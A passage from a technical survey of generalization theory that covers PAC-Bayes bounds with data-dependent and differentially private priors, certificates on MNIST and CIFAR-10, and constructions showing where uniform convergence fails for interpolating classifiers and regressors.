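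A common remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the final weights and bound the generalization gap of the noisy weights. Haghifam and colleagues prove that this does not work here, even if one chooses the amount of noise with full knowledge of the distribution. With so many coordinates, noise that leaves the loss nearly unchanged must have variance exponentially small in n. The informative weights have moved by order n^(−1.5), and such noise is far too small to hide that movement.

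They consider this a reason to doubt the use of Gaussian noise in analyses of deep learning, although they acknowledge that such analyses have produced informative bounds for neural networks. The construction is extreme, requiring 629 million parameters for 20 examples. It rules out a PAC-Bayes proof of the worst-case rate for gradient descent, but it does not imply that the bounds fail on ordinary problems.

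### Types of prior compared on thresholds

The table compares the types of prior for thresholds on N ordered inputs. The numbers are for 1,000 examples, 95% confidence, and labels that some threshold fits perfectly.

| Type of prior | What it may depend on | What it can certify for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| One prior for all distributions | The class and the learning rule | With uniform weights, a gap of at most 0.160 for N = 2⁶⁴, but nothing once N is large enough |
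| One prior for each distribution | The class, the learning rule and the data distribution | A gap of at most 0.077 for a rule designed for that distribution; for any rule fixed in advance, some distribution on a large enough domain defeats either the bound or the rule |
| Swap-invariant prior | All 2,000 points in the sample and ghost sample, but not which point of each pair the learner observed | A divergence of at most 7.6 and a gap of at most 0.193, for every N |
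| Unrestricted prior | The sample itself | Nothing without a separate argument or an added charge |

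## Priors built from data, and what the resulting bounds certify

A prior fixed before training is usually a poor match for a trained neural network. If training moves each of a million weights by one prior standard deviation, the KL divergence is 500,000, far too large for a useful bound with a sample of 60,000. A prior centered near the trained weights would make the divergence small, but finding that center requires data, and the standard PAC-Bayes proof fails if the prior depends on the sample in an unrestricted way. Keeping some of the data independent of the prior repairs the proof, as does adding a penalty to the bound for the dependence.

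### Training the prior on part of the data

The simplest repair splits the sample in two. The learner trains a prior π₁ on the first part and evaluates the bound on the m examples in the second. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ,

kl( E_ρ R̂₂(h) ‖ E_ρ R(h) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π₁) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m,

where R̂₂ is the average loss on the second part. To see why this is valid, hold the first part fixed. The prior is then a fixed distribution and the second part is a fresh sample, so the proof can exchange its two averages as before. The posterior may still depend on both parts, because the bound covers every posterior at once.

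Training the prior on part of the data leaves fewer examples for computing the bound, so the bound has a smaller denominator. Suppose the divergence from a data-independent prior is 200. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root bound is 0.322. If a prior trained on 500 of those examples lowers the divergence to 20, the bound computed on the other 500 is 0.164. In this example, the split tightens the bound only if it brings the divergence below about 97. In *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, Wu and Seldin (2022) note that splitting strengthens the bounds for some data sets and weakens them for others.

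### When the prior and posterior are the same model

Suppose the prior and the posterior both put all their mass on the model h trained on the first part. The divergence is zero, and the bound becomes

kl( R̂₂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ln(2√m/δ) / m.

This is a slightly loose version of an ordinary held-out test bound. For a single model fixed before testing, Wu and Seldin quote a direct argument that replaces ln(2√m/δ) with ln(1/δ). Under the 0–1 loss, the number of test errors is binomial, and calculating its tail exactly gives a still tighter bound. If the model makes 200 errors on 10,000 held-out examples, the upper bound on its risk at 95% confidence is 2.62% with ln(2√m/δ), 2.36% with ln(1/δ) and 2.25% with the exact binomial tail. Whether PAC-Bayes bounds need the extra ln(2√m) is a long-standing open question.

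The extra term matters most for small samples. With 30 examples, no training errors and zero divergence, the PAC-Bayes bound is 16.4%. A test bound gives 16.2% from 17 error-free examples, which leaves 13 for training. If the divergence is 3, the PAC-Bayes bound rises to 24.4%, and 11 error-free test examples are enough to match it. PAC-Bayes can still give a tighter guarantee when training on all 30 examples improves the classifier a lot. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes Be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), Foong and colleagues studied this trade-off on artificial one-dimensional problems, optimizing both the prior and the form of the bound. The resulting bounds were competitive with common test bounds, but the sharpest test bounds gave better guarantees.

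### Swapping the two parts

In a simple split, the examples used to train the prior do not count toward the measured error. Wu and Seldin describe a remedy by Mhammedi and coauthors that splits the data into equal halves and uses each half for both purposes. A forward pass trains a prior on the first half and a posterior on the second, and a backward pass does the reverse. The final posterior is the average of the two posteriors, and the divergence term is the average of its divergences from the two priors. Each prior is independent of the half used to test it, so both guarantees hold simultaneously by a union bound.

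Every example now contributes to the measured error, but the denominator is still n/2. Averaging two bounds that each use 500 examples does not give the width of a bound that uses 1,000, because the union bound does not account for errors in the two halves canceling out.

Bastian and colleagues apply the same idea to majority votes. The learner uses each half of the data to build the voters and the prior for one vote, then fits that vote's weights on the other half. Their theorem bounds a weighted average of the two votes' risks. If the weights in this average are equal and the certified average is 5%, one vote could have a risk of 10% if the other has zero risk. A user who deploys only one vote therefore gets a weaker guarantee than 5%, unless they choose the vote by a coin toss and accept a guarantee on the average over the toss.

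### A finite menu of priors

Another construction uses the whole sample both to choose the prior and to evaluate the bound. Before seeing the data, the user writes down K priors and takes a union bound over them, and can then use the smallest of the K bounds. This adds ln K to the numerator, which is 4.6 for a hundred priors. With 60,000 examples, that adds less than 0.0001 to the right-hand side of the kl bound.

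A menu works well for choosing one or two quantities, such as the prior's standard deviation, but it cannot be used to choose the center of a prior over many weights. With only two possible centers for each of 1.2 million weights, ln K would be about 832,000, and that term alone would make the bound vacuous for 60,000 examples.

### Priors learned with differential privacy

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, train the prior on the same examples used to compute the bound. They use pure differential privacy to limit how much the prior can reveal about the sample, so replacing one example can change the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^ε.

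The proof goes through a quantity called approximate max-information. For a small number β, it is the smallest k such that every event involving the sample and the prior satisfies

P(event) ≤ eᵏ · P₀(event) + β,

where P₀ is the probability the event would have if the prior came from a separate, independent sample. Now let the event be "some posterior violates the PAC-Bayes bound". For an independent prior, the ordinary theorem can make P₀ as small as we like, at the cost of a larger logarithm. Setting β = δ/2 and P₀ = e⁻ᵏ·δ/2 keeps the total failure probability at δ or below, and gives

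kl( E_ρ R̂(h) ‖ E_ρ R(h) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + k + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n.

Using the data twice adds a penalty of k + ln 2, where the ln 2 is negligible. For an ε-private algorithm, k is at most nε²/2 + ε√(n·ln(4/δ)/2).

With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε = 1 gives a penalty of about 30,400, which makes the risk bound 40% even with no training errors and zero divergence. At ε = 0.1, the penalty falls to 336 and the bound to 0.6%. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) recommends shrinking ε like 1/√n, which here means ε = 0.004 and a penalty of about 2. But stronger privacy also limits how much the prior can depend on the data, and a prior that depends little on the data leaves a large divergence.

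Dziugaite and Roy propose drawing the center of the prior from a Gibbs posterior, which is private if its temperature is high enough, meaning that λ is small. Nobody can sample from this distribution exactly for a neural network, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. They prove that the center only has to lie close to a private one, because a small shift in the center of a Gaussian prior changes the divergence only slightly. They could not measure how close their sampled centers came to private ones, so they checked whether the error on test data ever exceeded the bound. It never did, but loose bounds would pass that check even if the sampling were poor.

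*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) removes this gap by bounding the max-information of algorithms used in practice. For ε-private algorithms, it reduces the leading term from nε²/2 to nε²/8, which lowers the risk bound from 40% to 12% in the example with ε = 1.

Lampert and colleagues' main results concern DP-SGD, the standard private training method for neural networks. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to every update. Gaussian noise does not satisfy pure privacy, only weaker definitions such as approximate privacy. Approximate privacy allows an additive change δ′, and they prove that it implies no finite bound on the max-information unless β is at least n·δ′. With 60,000 examples and β = 0.025, δ′ must therefore be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷. They also prove a bound for Rényi privacy, which suits DP-SGD better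 and puts no such limit on β.

When DP-SGD passes over the data only once in separate batches, the leading term of their explicit bound is n/σ², where σ is the ratio of the noise in each update to the clipping length. Dividing by n leaves 1/σ², so more data does not reduce this part of the bound unless the noise also increases. Keeping it below 0.01 requires noise more than ten times the clipping length, which is the most any one example can contribute to an update. Larger data sets help indirectly by allowing larger batches, which make the same noise less harmful.

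### Carrying confidence from one prior to the next

Data often arrive in batches, and it is natural to use each posterior as the next prior. With six batches of 10,000 examples, the standard bound for the last posterior has 10,000 in its denominator, whether the prior came from 50,000 examples or from 50. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls this pipeline "leaky" because each update discards the record of how much evidence supported the prior.

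*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) fixes the leak with an identity. Write R(ρ) for the average risk of a posterior, let ρₜ be the posterior after stage t, and choose γ between 0 and 1. Then

R(ρₜ) = [ R(ρₜ) − γ·R(ρₜ₋₁) ] + γ·R(ρₜ₋₁).

The bracketed term is an excess loss, the new posterior's loss minus γ times the old one's. A PAC-Bayes bound with ρₜ₋₁ as the prior bounds this term, using examples that were not used to construct ρₜ₋₁. The last term is γ times a risk that the previous stage has already bounded. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the risk falls from 10% to 8% in one stage. The excess loss is then 3%, and the final bound is 8% plus the full uncertainty about the excess loss and half the uncertainty from the previous stage. After three more stages, the weight on that earlier uncertainty falls to one sixteenth.

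This helps only if the bound on the excess loss is tight, and the usual kl bound is not. In the simplest case, γ = 1, if the new and old classifiers disagree on 2% of examples and each is right on half of those, the excess loss is 0 on 98% of examples, 1 on 1%, and −1 on 1%. With a complexity term of 0.001, rescaling these losses to lie between 0 and 1 and applying the kl bound leaves an uncertainty of 0.045. Wu and Seldin's split-kl inequality reduces this to 0.009 by bounding the frequencies of 1 and −1 separately and subtracting. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* extends the inequality to losses with more than three values, which occur when γ is below 1.

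In Wu and Seldin's experiments with linear classifiers, excess losses made little difference once the priors came from half of the data. They attribute this to the divergence already being small. The recursive method is most useful when one split leaves a substantial divergence that further updates can reduce.

### Certificates on image benchmarks

Most experiments use two datasets of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles. Random guessing gives an error rate of about 90% on either.

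In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first informative PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks, using a prior selected by a union bound. According to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025), the result revived interest in data-dependent priors. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported tighter certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tightest of which used priors trained on part of the data.

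In their 2018 experiment on MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy first trained at a high temperature to find a center for the prior, then at a lower temperature to fit the posterior more closely. At three successively lower temperatures, the test error fell from 12% to 7% to 6%, but the bound rose from 21% to 35% to 65%. The more accurate networks had moved farther from the prior, and their divergence from it grew faster than their error fell.

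They compared this with a bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, whose prior is a Gibbs distribution based on the true risk instead of the training error. That bound replaces the divergence with a quantity that depends only on the temperature and the sample size, so this quantity is the same for real and random labels. Once the temperature is low enough for a network to memorize random labels, the bound must be vacuous for real labels too. On MNIST, the bound was 26% at the highest of the three temperatures and vacuous at the other two. The private bound keeps the actual divergence, which can stay small when the data are easy to learn.

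Lampert and colleagues compared data-independent and private priors on the same tasks, optimizing a PAC-Bayes bound over Gaussian posteriors in each case. The one-pass version of DP-SGD used each example once, and the other drew random batches over many passes. The table gives the average over three runs.

| Task and number of weights | Prior | Training error | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million | Data-independent | 10.4% | 32.5% |
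| MNIST, 1.2 million | DP-SGD, one pass | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, 1.2 million | DP-SGD, random batches | 14.4% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 9,946 | Data-independent | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 9,946 | DP-SGD, random batches | 53.4% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million | Data-independent | – | Vacuous |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million | DP-SGD, random batches | 62.9% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million | Data-independent | – | Vacuous |
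| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million | DP-SGD, random batches | 64.8% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the private priors led to higher training errors but tighter bounds. The total complexity in the numerator fell from about 8,200 with the data-independent prior to about 1,500 with random batches. Most of that 1,500 is the max-information, 1,224, which is the penalty for learning the prior from the data. On CIFAR-10, the private prior gave an informative bound for networks with millions of weights, while the data-independent prior gave none. Lampert and colleagues believe these are the first such bounds for networks of this size that require neither compression nor data splitting and cover an algorithm used in practice. But the networks are inaccurate. The largest misclassifies almost two thirds of its own training images, because the noise that keeps the max-information low also interferes with learning.

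A plain test set gives a much tighter bound. If the best MNIST posterior in the table also erred on 14.4% of 10,000 held-out images, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence would be 15.0%, compared with its PAC-Bayes bound of 23.3%. Lampert and colleagues warn against using their bounds as a guide for practitioners. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. A test set also bounds the error of one fixed network, whereas these PAC-Bayes bounds cover only the average error over a posterior.

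### Certifying a model and explaining its training

A bound can certify that a particular model has a low error rate, or it can help explain why training produces models that generalize. A held-out test bound certifies the error rate very well but, as Nagarajan objected, does not help explain generalization at all. A PAC-Bayes bound with a split sample becomes a test bound when the posterior equals the prior, so it may have the same limitation.

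Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that this is what happens in practice. To get a tight certificate, people center a narrow Gaussian prior on a network trained on the first part of the data. The narrow prior keeps the posterior very close to it, so the second part of the data does little more than test that network. They reanalyzed fourteen results by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and found that an ordinary test bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate in thirteen. The network used as the prior must already generalize well, and the theorem doesn't explain why it does.

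They support this with a theorem about what any such bound can depend on. For Catoni's bound, substituting the Gibbs posterior gives the smallest possible guarantee,

−(1/λ)·ln E_π [ e^(−λ·R̂(h)) ] + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8n).

The data enter this formula only through the distribution of training errors among hypotheses drawn from the prior, so two classes with the same distribution get the same guarantee, even if one contains linear classifiers and the other deep networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove the same for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature. A good bound therefore requires a prior that gives enough mass to accurate hypotheses when the labels are real, but not when they are random.

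The prior mass required depends heavily on the bound. They calculate that certifying an error of 1.5% with Catoni's bound, given 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence, requires a prior mass of about 5 × 10⁻¹² on classifiers with a training error below about 1.7%. A prior that sorted MNIST images perfectly into ten groups but assigned the digit names in random order would put more than enough mass on such classifiers. A prior that sorted them perfectly into twenty groups and labeled each group at random would put too little, since all twenty labels are right with probability 10⁻²⁰.

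The second example is less damaging than it looks, because a tighter bound is available. A posterior on the correct labeling has a divergence of 46, which gives 2.0% under Catoni's bound with the best λ. Seeger and Maurer's bound, which is much tighter when there are no training errors, gives 0.09%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would relax their requirements, and their broader conclusion still holds with this one. A prior that guesses every label independently gives a mass below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ to classifiers with an error under 1.65%. A posterior restricted to those classifiers has a divergence above 115,000, so even Seeger and Maurer's bound is above 85%. A useful prior must already favor functions that suit the images, and whatever makes it favor them is what explains generalization.

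In some cases, though, the posterior does improve on the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with 500 training examples and two classifiers, one that makes no errors and one that is wrong half the time. The average error under a uniform prior is 25%, but Catoni's bound for the best posterior is 6.2%. The improvement comes from using the data to select between the two classifiers. The objection applies to cases where this selection was made before the bound was applied.

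In *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2021), Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues showed that even the best prior chosen with full knowledge of the distribution can give a weaker bound than a prior that also uses part of the sample. The difference can determine whether the bound is vacuous. They therefore defended training the prior on data as more than a practical substitute for knowing the distribution.

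No distribution-dependent prior worked for the nearest-neighbor rule for thresholds when the inputs were powers of ten, but a data-dependent prior can. On those inputs, the rule's boundary depends only on the smallest example labeled +1. Suppose we train a prior on the first 900 of 1,000 examples by putting all its mass on the threshold that the rule returns. With probability 0.9, the smallest example labeled +1 is among those 900. The remaining 100 examples then do not change the rule's output, so the divergence is zero and the bound is 5.8%, however many inputs are possible. The data-dependent prior succeeds because of how the rule learns, since the first 900 examples usually determine its output.

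That fact explains why the threshold from 1,000 examples is as good as the one from 900, but the evidence that the earlier threshold is good comes from its performance on the last 100 examples. A complete explanation would also need an argument about the first 900, such as the one based on the ordering of the inputs.

Private priors go further toward explaining generalization, because the bound covers the whole training process and does not rely on held-out data. If the posterior equals the private prior, the divergence is zero and the bound consists of the training error, the max-information and a small logarithmic term. For the MNIST network trained with random batches, the bound is 24.8% and the training error is 16.4%. This network generalizes because clipping and noise limit how much its weights can depend on the sample. That explanation does not apply to a network trained without noise,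 which may generalize better but has no comparable limit on its max-information.

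## Trained models for which uniform convergence fails

Most networks are trained without added noise, and theorists have often tried to explain their generalization by using norms of the weights to bound the gap between training and test error. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) evaluated two such bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST one example at a time. As the training set grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the norms grew with the sample. With sixteen times as much data, the error is about 3.3 times smaller and the bounds are at least 6.6 times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

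A better choice of norm might have solved this problem, so Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classifier that generalizes well but has no useful two-sided uniform bound (a bound on |gap(h)|).

### A linear classifier that memorizes noise

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2y·u, where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z is independent of the label and has p independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 32/p, so its squared length is about 32.

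The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. Each step adds y times the input to the weights. After n examples, the signal weights are 2n·u and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum h(x), so it is right whenever the score y·h(x) is positive.

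The signal adds 2n·u · 2u = 4 to every score. The noise weights include each training example's own noise vector, which adds its squared length, about 32, to that example's score. The other n − 1 noise vectors add a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32·√(n/p), which is about 1 with 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates.

| Input | Signal | Its own noise | Other examples' noise | Score |
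|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | 0 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| New example | 4 | None | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier makes no training errors and is wrong on about 4 in 100,000 new examples. But if we negate the noise part of every training example and keep the signals and labels, the classifier misclassifies all 1,000 resulting examples.

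### One excluded set for all hypotheses

Let S′ be a sample S with its noise negated. Gaussian noise is as likely to be z as −z, so S′ has the same distribution as S.

A uniform bound at 95% confidence is allowed to fail on a set of samples with total probability 5%. Once such a set is excluded, the bound only has to cover the hypotheses that training returns on the remaining samples. Nagarajan and Kolter call the bound over this class the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform bound, because any smaller class would leave out some of those hypotheses.

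S′ and the original sample S each fall in the excluded set with probability at most 5%, so with probability at least 90% neither does. For nearly all of these samples, the trained classifier h_S has a risk of about 0.00004 and misclassifies every example in S′. Since h_S belongs to the class and S′ is not excluded, the bound must hold for h_S on S′, where its empirical risk is 1. The bound is therefore at least one minus the test error, or about 1 − 0.00004.

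Excluding S′ would help only with h_S. The probability of drawing a sample on which a fixed h_S does badly is almost zero, so if each hypothesis could have its own excluded set, each set would need almost no probability. This is why the fixed-hypothesis bound holds. But every sample is the noise-negated version of some other sample, so every sample is bad for some classifier that training could have returned, and a common excluded set with probability 5% cannot contain every sample.

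The memorizer's class also had a bad hypothesis for each sample, and the memorizer always chose it. Here the learner almost never chooses the hypothesis that is bad for its own sample. After seeing S, it returns h_S, which does badly on S′.

### A separate value for each hypothesis

Nagarajan and Kolter stress that hypothesis-dependent bounds fail in the same way. Suppose that, with probability at least 95%, |gap(h)| ≤ ε(h) for every h at once. Since S′ has the same distribution as S, the bound holds on S′ for at least 95% of draws of S. On S′, the absolute gap of h_S is about 0.99996, so ε(h_S) must be at least that large. The bound is therefore vacuous for about 95% or more of training sets, even if ε was chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

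The norm-based bound for support vector machines is one example. The weight vector is about 6√n long, so the ratio of its length to √n is about 6 for every sample size n.

This argument applies only if ε(h_S) is the same on S and S′. A bound ε(h, S) that also depends on the sample could be small for h_S on S and close to 1 on S′. For instance, the argument does not rule out bounds based on Li and Xu's pointwise dimension, which measures distances between hypotheses partly through their losses on the sample.

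The proof also extends to two ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a guarantee for a single classifier. One adds the differences between the classifier's loss and the posterior's average loss, both on the sample and on new data. The other uses a posterior so narrow that it changes the classifier's scores by less than a chosen margin. If the test error is ε and δ is below 1/12, the guarantee is at least about 0.22 − ε with the first method and 1 − 3.5ε with the second. A guarantee of 0.22 is not vacuous, but more data cannot improve it. Neither result covers the bound for the posterior itself, whose added randomness may hide the memorized noise. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that this explains the good bounds in earlier work on compressed or randomized networks.

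### What the proof assumes

The theorem for the linear classifier relies on these conditions:

- The bound is two-sided.
- Its value does not depend on the sample, except through the hypothesis.
- The noise is Gaussian and symmetric, so the negated sample has the same distribution as the original.
- The learner starts from zero and uses no explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.
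- The failure probability δ is below 1/4. The proof adds the probabilities of four unwanted events, each at most δ.
- The number of noise coordinates p is at least of order n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε), where ε is the test error.

The theorem's constants require about 13 million noise coordinates for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence, but the direct calculation above shows that one million is enough.

The last condition means that p must grow with n. For a fixed p, linear classifiers have a finite VC dimension, so uniform convergence eventually holds. The test error also rises with n if p stays fixed. With 10,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the other examples' noise has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the classifier misclassifies about 11% of new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this rise as an artifact of a simplified example. If the learner also had to estimate the direction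 of the signal, the error from that estimate would fall with n and could dominate when p is large enough.

The theorem is consistent with the equivalence between uniform convergence and learnability in binary classification, because that equivalence concerns success under every distribution, while here one algorithm succeeds under one distribution. The classifiers it returns do not form a learnable class, because some of them fit wrong labels on a particular set of n inputs while remaining accurate elsewhere. If an adversary puts half the probability on such a set, any learner has a risk of at least about 1/16, by a version of the earlier coin-tossing argument, even though some classifier in the class has risk near zero.

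### A network trained on two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained in the usual way. Their data were points in 1,000 dimensions, with one class spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent until it classified 99% of the training points by a wide margin. As the number of training examples n grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

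They then moved every training point straight to the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it, even with more than 60,000 points. In plots, the decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. Around new points, the boundary usually ran between the spheres. The argument for the linear classifier applies here, with the moved points in place of the noise-negated ones.

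The effect depends on the settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network made no errors on either the test data or the moved points, so the argument gives no lower bound. The network also misclassifies fewer of the moved points when the training set is too large relative to the network's width and input dimension.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence fails for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights, where the number of dimensions needs to grow only like ln n. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small fluctuations near the training data. In 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues still considered it unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks, and cited evidence on both sides.

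### One-sided bounds and interpolating predictors

On the noise-negated sample, the empirical error of h_S is much higher than its risk. A guarantee against overfitting only has to rule out an empirical error much lower than the risk, just as nontrivial consistency requires only one-sided convergence. In the linear example, a one-sided bound is easy to state because nearly every classifier that training returns has a risk of about 0.00004, and the risk minus the empirical error cannot exceed the risk. However, this argument assumes the low risk that a generalization bound is supposed to establish.

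In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) looked for a one-sided argument that does not presuppose its conclusion. They studied linear regression with squared loss, in which a few features determine the label up to noise of variance σ². A huge number of junk features, with total variance λ, have no effect on the label. The learner returns the shortest weight vector that interpolates the data, meaning it fits every training label exactly, including the noise.

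The junk features of different examples are almost orthogonal, so the learner can use them to fit the noise in each training label without changing its predictions on new inputs. It then predicts like ridge regression, which penalizes long weight vectors, trained on the useful features alone. If λ grows more slowly than n, the learner's risk approaches σ², the lowest possible.

Negating the junk features shows that two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. In the simplest case, with no useful features, the predictor trained on the negated sample predicts −y wherever the original label is y. Its average squared loss on the original sample is therefore about 4σ², while its risk is about σ². Any two-sided uniform bound must then be at least about 3σ², which is too large to show that the risk approaches σ².

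Zhou and colleagues then restricted the bound to predictors with zero training error and limited length. They proved that if the limit is α times the length of the shortest interpolator, the largest risk among these predictors tends to α²σ². This is σ², the lowest possible risk, when α = 1, and 1.21σ² when α = 1.1.

The shortest interpolator has a squared length of about σ²n/λ, and any other interpolator differs from it only in directions the sample does not constrain. One unit of squared length in such a direction adds at most about λ/n to the risk. An interpolator that is 10% longer has about 0.21σ²n/λ more squared length, so its risk is higher by at most about 0.21σ².

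The negation argument does not apply to the theorem because the class of interpolators changes with the sample. A predictor trained on S does not fit the negated sample exactly, so the bound need not hold for it on that sample. The bound effectively depends on both the hypothesis and the sample, because it applies only when the training error is zero.

The proof requires Gaussian data and lets the number of junk features go to infinity. It also needs exact constants, because a bound too large by a factor of two would allow a risk of 2σ². An earlier result of a similar form had a factor of 200,000 times the cube of ln n. Zhou and colleagues left the case of predictors with small but nonzero training error to later work.

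### A nearby predictor that does converge uniformly

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate Q, a predictor that behaves much like h_S but depends less on the sample. They split the gap into three parts:

R(h_S) − R̂(h_S) = [R(h_S) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h_S)].

Only the middle bracket needs a uniform bound, and only over the possible surrogates.

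In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a natural surrogate sets the noise weights to zero, leaving few enough weights for ordinary uniform bounds to work. The last bracket is zero because neither classifier makes training errors. The first bracket is about 0.00004, but showing this takes the direct calculation above. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this surrogate and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence explains only one part of the gap and that the rest needs other tools.

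For linear regression with noisy labels, their surrogate is the shortest interpolator of the same data with the label noise removed. Its loss on the actual labels is about σ², so the last bracket does not vanish. The first bracket goes to zero under known conditions on the variances of the features. Negrea and colleagues originally claimed a result under weaker conditions, but corrected it after Alexander Tsigler found an error.

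A third example shows how little a surrogate may need to forget. The inputs are bit strings, and the learner errs only on the complements of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped. Its risk is tiny, but it misclassifies the complement of its whole training set, which is as likely a sample as the original. The surrogate forgets the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. It therefore errs on a given complement only if the redrawn bits match the originals, which happens with probability about 2^(−k). For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, the theorem bounds the learner's expected gap by 0.014 when k = 20 and by about 0.00001 when k = 30.

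A surrogate that discards all information about the sample is the same for every sample, so its uniform bound is trivial and the last bracket contains the whole original problem. A surrogate that discards nothing is h_S itself. The method's usefulness therefore depends on the choice of surrogate, and the surrogates in these examples require knowledge of the true labels or the distribution. They can be used to prove results about an algorithm, but a user cannot compute a bound from them with only one network and one sample. A user can compute a PAC-Bayes posterior centered on the trained weights and use it as the surrogate. The first and last brackets must then still be controlled, but only for the actual hypothesis and sample. The derandomized bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter ruled out control them on every sample that is not excluded, including S′.

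### Stability in the linear example

Nagarajan and Kolter also suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative. If we replace one training example in the linear problem, that example's score drops from about 36 to about 4, so the new classifier still gets it right. The loss on a typical example barely changes, so the classifier is stable on average. But the score of the removed example's noise-negated copy rises from −28 to 4, which changes its loss from 1 to 0. Stability bounds that require a small change in loss on every possible example therefore also fail here.

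*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses stability to bound the generalization gap of networks that fit their data with the smallest possible norm. The bound is of order β·ln n·ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n), where β measures the effect of changing the sample, and it vanishes if β shrinks like any positive power of 1/n. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), no sharp theorem yet separates the cases where stability explains generalization from those where it cannot.

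### Bounds computed from the model and the sample size

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, also objected that Nagarajan and Kolter's example only makes a good model look bad. They therefore studied upper bounds on excess risk, which here means the risk above the lowest possible risk. Their theorem covers every bound ε(h, n, δ) that depends only on the learned model h, the sample size n and the confidence level δ, however it is derived.

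Bartlett and Long considered bounds that hold for all distributions with tails roughly no heavier than a standard Gaussian's, and that don't get worse too quickly as the sample grows. They proved that for any such bound, there are Gaussian input distributions under which the shortest interpolator's excess risk is at most of order 1/√n with high probability. Under these same distributions, the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2 for most sample sizes.

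The proof compares two distributions that produce the same models. The first uses a fixed set of 2,000 inputs, drawn once from a Gaussian. Each example pairs a random input from this set with a fresh noisy label. A sample of 1,386 examples then contains about 1,000 different inputs, of which about 693 appear exactly once. At each of those 693, the interpolator reproduces a single noisy label, which adds the noise variance σ² to its expected loss there. Its excess risk is therefore at least (693/2,000)σ², or about 0.35σ².

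Under the second distribution, every input is a new draw from the Gaussian. Each label is an average of one or more noisy labels, and the number averaged follows the same proportions as for the distinct inputs in the first sample. The shortest interpolator depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each, so 1,000 examples from this distribution produce models with the same distribution as before. But new inputs never coincide with training inputs, and the excess risk is small. A bound that depends only on the model and the sample size must be large in the first case to be valid, so it is also large in the second. The sample sizes differ, 1,386 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, but the condition on how the bound changes with n accounts for this.

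Adding the training error to the bound does not solve the problem. Under the first distribution, repeated inputs with conflicting labels leave a training error of about 0.28σ², while the risk is at least about 1.42σ². A bound on the gap must therefore be at least 1.14σ². If the bound never increases with n, it must also be at least 1.14σ² under the second distribution, where the training error is zero and the risk is only about 0.83σ².

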